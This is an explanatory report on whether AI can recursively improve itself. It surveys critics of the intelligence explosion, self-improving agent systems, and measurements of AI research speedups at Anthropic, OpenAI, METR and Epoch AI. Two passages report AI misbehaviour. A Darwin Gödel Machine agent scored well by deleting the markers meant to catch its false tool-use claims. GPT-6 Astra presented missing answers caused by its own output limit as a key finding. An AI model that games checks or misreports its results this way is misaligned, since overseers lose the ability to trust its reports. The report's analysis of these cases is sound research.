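The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, rejects the concept of an intelligence explosion. His 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* argued that intelligence is always fitted to a situation. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary of the argument, which describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. According to the summary, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and the environment is what currently limits it. In a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2018), Chollet adds that none of the billions of human brains that have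 come and gone has designed an intelligence greater than its own.

This exposes a gap in step 3 of Good's argument. An ultraintelligent machine is better at design than any single person, but people design computers together, using tools and knowledge that nobody could recreate alone, so a machine could be better than every individual and still much worse than the civilisation that built it.

The best reply is that an AI company would run huge numbers of copies of a model rather than a single artificial brain, and each copy would have learned from much of what civilisation has written down. Language models partly fit Chollet's view, since so much of their ability comes from human text, but they also undermine his conclusion, because a company can copy a trained model in minutes. The brain matters as well as the culture around it, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn physics.

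Chollet also denied that any intelligence is truly general. Under the mathematical "no free lunch" theorems, no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum post criticising his essay, points out that this doesn't prevent some minds from being fairly general in the actual world. Recent AI strengthens the objection, since similar training now produces systems that write software, prove theorems and translate. When Chollet complained on Twitter about the quality of his critics, Yudkowsky responded in detail in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

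In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give a more recent version of Chollet's view. They reject the picture of one enormous mind raising itself to godlike intelligence, and expect AI development to be plural, social and entangled with people. This is a good objection to the seed AI of 2001, but a weaker one to millions of automated researchers dividing up the work, since they would also be plural and social.

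### How much evidence an explosion needs

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants Good more than Chollet does. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that the growth of machine intelligence will then keep accelerating until it vastly exceeds human intelligence. He considers this claim so implausible at the outset that it needs many excellent arguments, and finds that its defenders have offered only a few suggestive ones.

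One of his reasons is that rapid growth often fades. A 1960 model extended the trend in world population and arrived at an infinite number of people by 2026. Another is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and people into the work. If AI research follows the same pattern, premise 3 is doubtful.

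However, falling research productivity doesn't show that a software loop will fizzle out. Chip capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, and keeping up that pace took only eighteen times as much research effort. Chips don't do research, so their improvement didn't directly enlarge the research workforce, but better algorithms in a software loop would. If the workforce had grown even a thousandth as much as chip capacity, it would have grown about 3,000-fold, far more than the eighteenfold increase needed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from evidence on software that feedback could overcome diminishing returns there too.

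Thorstad can answer that more computation doesn't necessarily mean equally more intelligence. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies computation by about 33 million, and he asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for machines to have become that much more intelligent. A large gain in efficiency might produce only a small gain in research ability. This is a good reason to distrust smooth curves labelled "intelligence". It is a weaker objection to Chan and colleagues, who claim only that years of progress might fit into months and want governments to prepare for that possibility. It can be reasonable to prepare for something we don't expect, as people do when they insure their houses against fire.

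### A normal technology

The doubts of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concern what happens after the research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, as a very important technology that people adopt gradually and can control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing what they do. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. An American system for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

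This mainly challenges premise 6, that AI would advance faster than people can adapt to it or oversee it. If institutions adopt AI slowly, a sudden improvement in the laboratory need not cause sudden change outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence forms a single scale with humans at one point and superintelligence further along. They think a system's *power* to change its surroundings matters more, and that people can restrict this power even as the system's abilities grow.

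Their account works better for hospitals than for AI companies. An AI company can use its own system for research without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily slow recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption also offers uneven protection, since a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers has fewer procedures to follow than the hospital does. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders get better tools as well, and that governments should concentrate on making society resilient. If their case about AI companies proves weak, governments would have to do that faster.

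### The "self" in self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what exactly is improving itself. He traces much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That progress doesn't show that AI is gaining the other abilities that self-improvement needs. Automated research has to replace a person's judgement with some signal of what counts as better. Salvaggio compares a completely closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound degrades into noise. Many AI agents also share the same training, so they are likely to converge on the same ideas.

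As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 conference. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't take feedback or abandon approaches that were clearly failing. He therefore denies premise 1, at least for full automation, and also the assumption in Good's step 4 that machines can keep the design process going by themselves. If people still have to choose the direction, then a company with AI tools is what improves, and its employees limit how fast it does so.

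Patel answers that AI research has plenty of measurable goals. The basic one is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others include how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Improvements on one measure often carry over to others. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, objects that most of the work of building general AI is defining a good measure that AI can't exploit by cheating.

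Salvaggio's microphone comparison doesn't fit pretraining well, because text that the model has never seen is a signal from outside the loop. It fits the choice of research directions better. Trammell also sees the sameness of today's AI agents as a severe limitation. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to make their agents more varied eventually. Whether the process strictly counts as "self"-improvement matters little, since one that needed ten people to set its goals could still be much faster than one that needs thousands to do everything.

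### Who gains from the story

Another objection concerns the people who make the forecasts. Salvaggio notes that talk of self-improvement was growing just as Anthropic prepared to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. In the same month METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, mostly thanks to help from AI. Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence from the public version, saying it might help competitors.

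*RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, collects similar complaints. The technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large early investments had gone to start-ups working on self-improvement. The business professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account of its progress, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The article describes recursive self-improvement as distant and notes that frightening stories can persuade people to hand over money.

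The charge doesn't refute any premise of the explosion view. It does weaken the evidence for premise 1, because much of that evidence comes from companies measuring themselves in ways outsiders can't check. It explains less convincingly why people believe the premises. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027* (2025) recounts that Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put millions of dollars of his shares at risk. Hinton and Bengio don't work for AI companies either. Nor do people with a financial interest in AI all predict rapid progress. Erdil and Besiroglu argued that progress would be slower while founding a company to automate work, and Patel, who interviewed them, had invested in it.

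For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least thirteen of those twenty did not work for frontier AI companies, since only seven of the 25 did at the time. The sample probably overstates the concern, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on the subject, asked some of them to recommend others, and got 25 acceptances from 182 invitations. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Self-interest might explain that difference, but so might company researchers' earlier access to stronger systems.

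## Whether AI systems can already improve themselves

AI systems can already improve parts of themselves and of one another. They edit the software around a model, speed up the code that trains it, and run experiments that people have set up. No system yet handles the whole job of producing its successor. In the tests so far, AI does well when somebody has defined success, and much worse when it has to decide what is worth trying and judge whether it worked.

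### Programs that rewrite their own code

The most rigorous design for a self-improving program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The program contains a formal description of its code, hardware, surroundings and goal, and it spends part of its time searching for proofs. It can change any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the change now serves the goal better than continuing to search. If the descriptions are correct, no change it makes lowers its expected success at that goal.

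The requirement for proof also stops the Gödel machine from doing much. Nobody can prove, for example, that a coding assistant will fix more bugs if it keeps longer notes, so someone has to test it. AI has become extremely good at proving theorems since 2003, but that doesn't solve the problem, because there are no axioms from which to derive anything useful about how a language model behaves on a real software project. The Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design.

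The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, tests changes to itself instead of proving that they are improvements. It begins with one coding agent, a language model inside a simple scaffold. The agent reads records of its failures, proposes a change to its scaffold and produces a modified copy, which then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system archives the copies that work, and later rounds can start from any of them, so a mediocre version can still lead to a good one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, compared with 20% at the start. Most programmers would recognise the changes, which included better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that generates several solutions and picks one.

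Some of the gain was recursive even in Yampolskiy's strict sense, because progress was slower when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes instead of letting improved agents edit themselves. But the model's weights and parts of the search procedure stayed fixed, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). With the weights fixed, the gains from a better scaffold eventually run out. Anthropic reports that AI models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly full marks within two years, presumably in large part because the models themselves improved.

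The Darwin Gödel Machine also improves only what its test rewards. In a side experiment, the researchers set it to reduce false reports of having used a tool. One agent got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect them.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system also from 2025, works on programs other than its own scaffold. A language model proposes edits to a piece of code, an automatic check scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more edits. AlphaEvolve runs on models from Google's Gemini family, and Google used it to make a calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

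Those two figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, which is why this loop levels off. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the calculation instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter. For further gains, someone has to keep finding other slow components, each with a reliable automatic score. AlphaEvolve did not change the model's design, data or training goals.

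Kirgis and colleagues list several newer loops of this kind. A system from the company Weco rewrites the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter and keeps the changes that score better on separate tests. Prime Intellect, another company, reports that its agents beat the human baseline at training a small language model quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. This is closer to what the explosion view requires, because the work changed a model's weights. However, a large model that helps train a smaller one has not produced its own successor. It is also hard to know how much Sol contributed, since OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this work.

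### How long a task AI can finish

Each of these loops has its own score, so they are difficult to compare. The most widely used general measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives an AI system the same tasks, and fits a curve to the system's success rate at each length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon will usually manage a ten-minute task and usually fail at a two-day one. (The two hours are the person's. The AI may take much less.)

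According to Anthropic, its best models had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It then added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and found a faster trend among models released since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer trend at one doubling about every three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. Anthropic's figures show less steady growth, about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

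This impressive trend is in coding, which the companies work especially hard to improve. METR is also running out of long tasks. It said that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Commenters on the forum post pointed out that recent progress looks steadier at an 80% success threshold than at 50%, and one reported that some METR staff suspected noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates. The 80% threshold matters more for automated research, because a system that fails half the time can't build on its own results, though it can still help a researcher who checks every one.

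### Easy scores and hard choices

Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, described earlier, shows how well AI can do when success is clearly measured. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, and calls its models superhuman at this part of the work.

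That seems fair, as long as "this part" is read narrowly. The company fixed both the goal and the checks in advance, and a 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain came on code that specialists already had good reason to tune. Anthropic also compared its result with a person's working day, which doesn't show how far a specialist would get in a month.

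Choosing what to do next is harder to score. In the Anthropic comparison mentioned earlier, the models were given only the work that came before each of the 129 wrong turns. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person chose the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

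Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like contest, since it picked moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. A model that always suggested something different from the researcher would do well on these 129 moments but might do very badly on the many others when the researcher was right. Claude may also prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure because all the models faced the same moments, though with so few moments, some of the 13-point gain could be chance. The results are decent evidence that the models' research judgement is improving, but they do little to show that it has overtaken people's.

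### Success rates on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI has tried to measure how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

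In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could bias the trend in either direction. They may have learned which tasks suit the agents, or grown confident enough to delegate vaguer ones.

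The average covers a wide range of success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the second result as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the 75% includes any tasks that agents finished with some help.

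These rates are much lower than the time horizons would suggest. In the first half of 2026, a leading model already had at least an even chance of completing METR tasks that would take a person 16 hours. In October, agents had less than an even chance of completing real assignments at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours. The models and the ways of estimating how long a person would take differ, but a gap that large probably has other causes too. Real assignments have unstated requirements and depend on a large body of code that keeps changing, whereas a good benchmark task, almost by definition, includes everything needed to solve it.

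### Open-ended research

All these tasks begin with a person deciding what to ask for. In the experiment that Salvaggio cites against full automation, Kirgis and colleagues went further and gave AI agents a whole research question. Their group includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who are both sceptical about rapid change, and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

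Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for experiments and full web access. The original authors gave one result a 2 and the other a 1 on a conference reviewer's scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went better than expected. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost everything that broke. They also started with hypotheses much like the human authors' initial ones.

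The agents gave up on their best ideas too soon. They tested them on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and their instructions encouraged them to use it.

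AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults. A separate copy of the model read each draft as a referee, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It objected, for instance, that one agent had hand-picked the traits it studied, and the human reviewer later raised the same objection. The agents added caveats but kept the flawed design. They seem to have treated a fatal objection like a minor one.

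If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, a company could use AI reviews as a training signal, which could help automate research. But the experiment included only bad papers, so it didn't test whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were judging an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them hard to please. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to come from one model or one set of tools. More importantly, Kirgis and colleagues themselves question how much of AI development is open-ended. If Favaro and Clark are right that most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, a company could automate much of that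 work with agents that can't write a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

Some AI-written papers have done better. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Chan and colleagues cite this as an early proof of concept. However, peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a developer who submits many papers can report only the successes. Anthropic's agents also did well in 2026 on a problem about supervising stronger AI. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

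Newer models still have this weakness. Epoch AI grades AI on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing charts, by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement.

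Hong and colleagues describe one kind of failure that can lower a system's score. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor who caught this could fix it in minutes, but in an unsupervised loop the false finding might shape the next experiment.

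However, Epoch AI has partly handed one job, making basic charts, to Claude Fable 5.1 because the model usually gets them right the first time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from Epoch's separate test of AI research ability.

### What still needs people

OpenAI divides AI research into six phases, following a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing it, building the code and data, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Agents now do much of the building and running. They are also good at troubleshooting, and one OpenAI team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with broken experiments because so few people came. In analysis, agents can find an obscure bug and still misread a result. Their writing is also often a problem. One grader in the NeurIPS experiment called a paper "dense and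 heavily hedged".

People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning also makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence on its own because a decision to commit a thousand chips can fit in one sentence.

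"Without human intervention" usually means nobody intervened between the assignment and the result. A person still chose the task and decided what to do with the result. Even the NeurIPS agents, which did their engineering unaided, needed people to patch a bug in their scaffold, extend their deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

A loop that ran without people would need far higher reliability. Suppose a project consists of twenty tasks in a row, and one undetected failure ruins it. An agent would need to succeed at each task about 97% of the time to have an even chance of finishing. With a 46% success rate per task, it would have about a 2% chance of completing the first five.

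An agent that can tell when it has failed can try again. If its attempts were independent, a 46% success rate would rise to 84% within three tries and 95% within five. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task once will tend to misunderstand it again. Still, the calculation suggests that automated research depends less on raw skill than on noticing mistakes, which the agents in both the NeurIPS experiment and Epoch AI's tests did badly.

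The system would also have to choose its own problems, divide limited chips among them, abandon those that weren't producing results, and judge whether the finished model was really better than the last. No published test covers all of that. A convincing test would give a system a current model, a fixed budget and no further instructions, and see whether it produced a better model. OpenAI's next goal is more modest: an automated researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, that would still work under human supervision.

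## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

AI can speed up research without being able to run a project alone. The speedup is hard to state as one number. Estimates for a single company, Anthropic, in a single year range from less than 2x to about 12x, and much of that spread exists because the estimates measure different things.

A company can look for AI's effect on its research in four measures: how much code its staff produce, how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it (the researcher's uplift), how fast its algorithms become more efficient, and how fast the overall capability of its models grows. An increase in one usually produces a smaller increase in the next, because research takes more than code, better algorithms take experiments as well as researchers, and capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. Code output can therefore increase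 eightfold while models improve less than twice as fast.

### From lines of code to research

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

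The 80% figure is even less informative about speed than the eightfold increase, which at least shows that more code is getting through review. If checking Claude's code took as long as writing it by hand, Claude could write all of it without saving anyone time.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and the two multiply together. If AI helps only with the code, then:

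*U* = *M*^β

Here *U* is the researcher's uplift, *M* is the growth in code output, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = ½, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa finds that the answer barely depends on whether the other work holds researchers up, because the eightfold increase is itself evidence on that point. Suppose every project needed code and thinking in fixed proportions, and AI wrote the code instantly. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could then double the time they spent thinking, so they would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much, which suggests that the proportions aren't that rigid. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls only to between 2.3 and 2.7.

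The inference fails if much of the extra code wasn't worth writing. Kwa says people at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the fixes saved that much work only if someone would otherwise have done them by hand.

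AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which lowers the estimated uplift to around 2. Output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of this growth, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

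An uplift in labour speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays fixed, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress.

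### How far to trust people's own estimates

A more direct method is to ask researchers, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true increase was "somewhat lower" but finds the overall claim plausible.

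The main reason for caution is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the new data. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably included many of those who benefited most from it, so the trial would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who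 ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) has since reported that newer models do speed developers up. Kwa reports that engineers and researchers in METR's surveys estimated their own uplift at a factor of about 2.

So the 2025 slowdown result is out of date, but nobody has replaced the trial with a better one, and companies still rely on surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that one of its models posed little risk of automating research. METR thought the results provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". On the fourfold figure, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. These details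 matter because a researcher might answer "four times" if they write code four times faster, even if they spend half the week on other things.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside evidence on overall progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

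The estimate covers well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the team held this view of the estimate.

The publicly visible evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. By this measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

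The interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that its main analysis may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high. It also suggests that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the lower figure could be misleading. The best models also already get nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, so the index has less and less room to show improvement.

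METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. For now, METR is mostly describing people who work faster with AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

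In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

Readers can't check METR's view of the causes because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, which would connect researchers' uplift to overall capability. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, and it implies that the company thinks the information is valuable. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it.

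METR has a fairly good claim to independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

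METR seems to have found a larger speed-up than people around it expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own estimates were much closer. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

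### Other ways to read the same trend

A lasting increase in the rate of progress is hard to tell from a single jump when there are few data points. Mythos Preview was far better than the models before it, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump and no other change in pace. The scores of unreleased models make that harder to believe, since they show the faster trend continuing. But a combination of a jump and a faster trend still fits the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found the later trend about 1.6 times as steep as the earlier one, instead of 1.9.

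The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious doubt, about the cause of the speedup, in a response to METR's assessment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's progress showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in pace in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

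This explanation fits METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster, since a company can get more from its compute by using a better method. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered at the beginning. It conflicts with the 80% that METR now credits to AI, but METR's reasons for that figure are redacted. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted the name of that factor.

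More data on the same trend might not settle the question, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024. Further acceleration would be better evidence for METR's view, because AI should help more as the models improve, whereas a company can adopt reasoning models only once.

Both readings are limited because the index consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI warned that the 2024 acceleration may not have extended to tasks that are harder to verify. Those include much of the work that AI agents still do badly, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

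### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

If AI really has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.)

Overall capability grows because companies use more training compute and find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that total to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and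 AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better algorithms, in turn, requires both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, which gives:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½

If AI adds labour but no compute, it must multiply the labour by four to double the pace of algorithmic progress, and by nine to triple it.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes progress twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Growth in hiring and compute was enough to offset this at the old pace, but at the new pace AI has to make up a growing shortfall. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed to sustain the doubled pace is now about 10, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

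A tenfold uplift would speed up research more than hiring ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the weight the formula gives to labour, which nobody has measured well. The table shows the uplift needed at the start of the acceleration under three weights, before adjusting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

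| Weight of labour in research | Algorithms improve twice as fast | Algorithms improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

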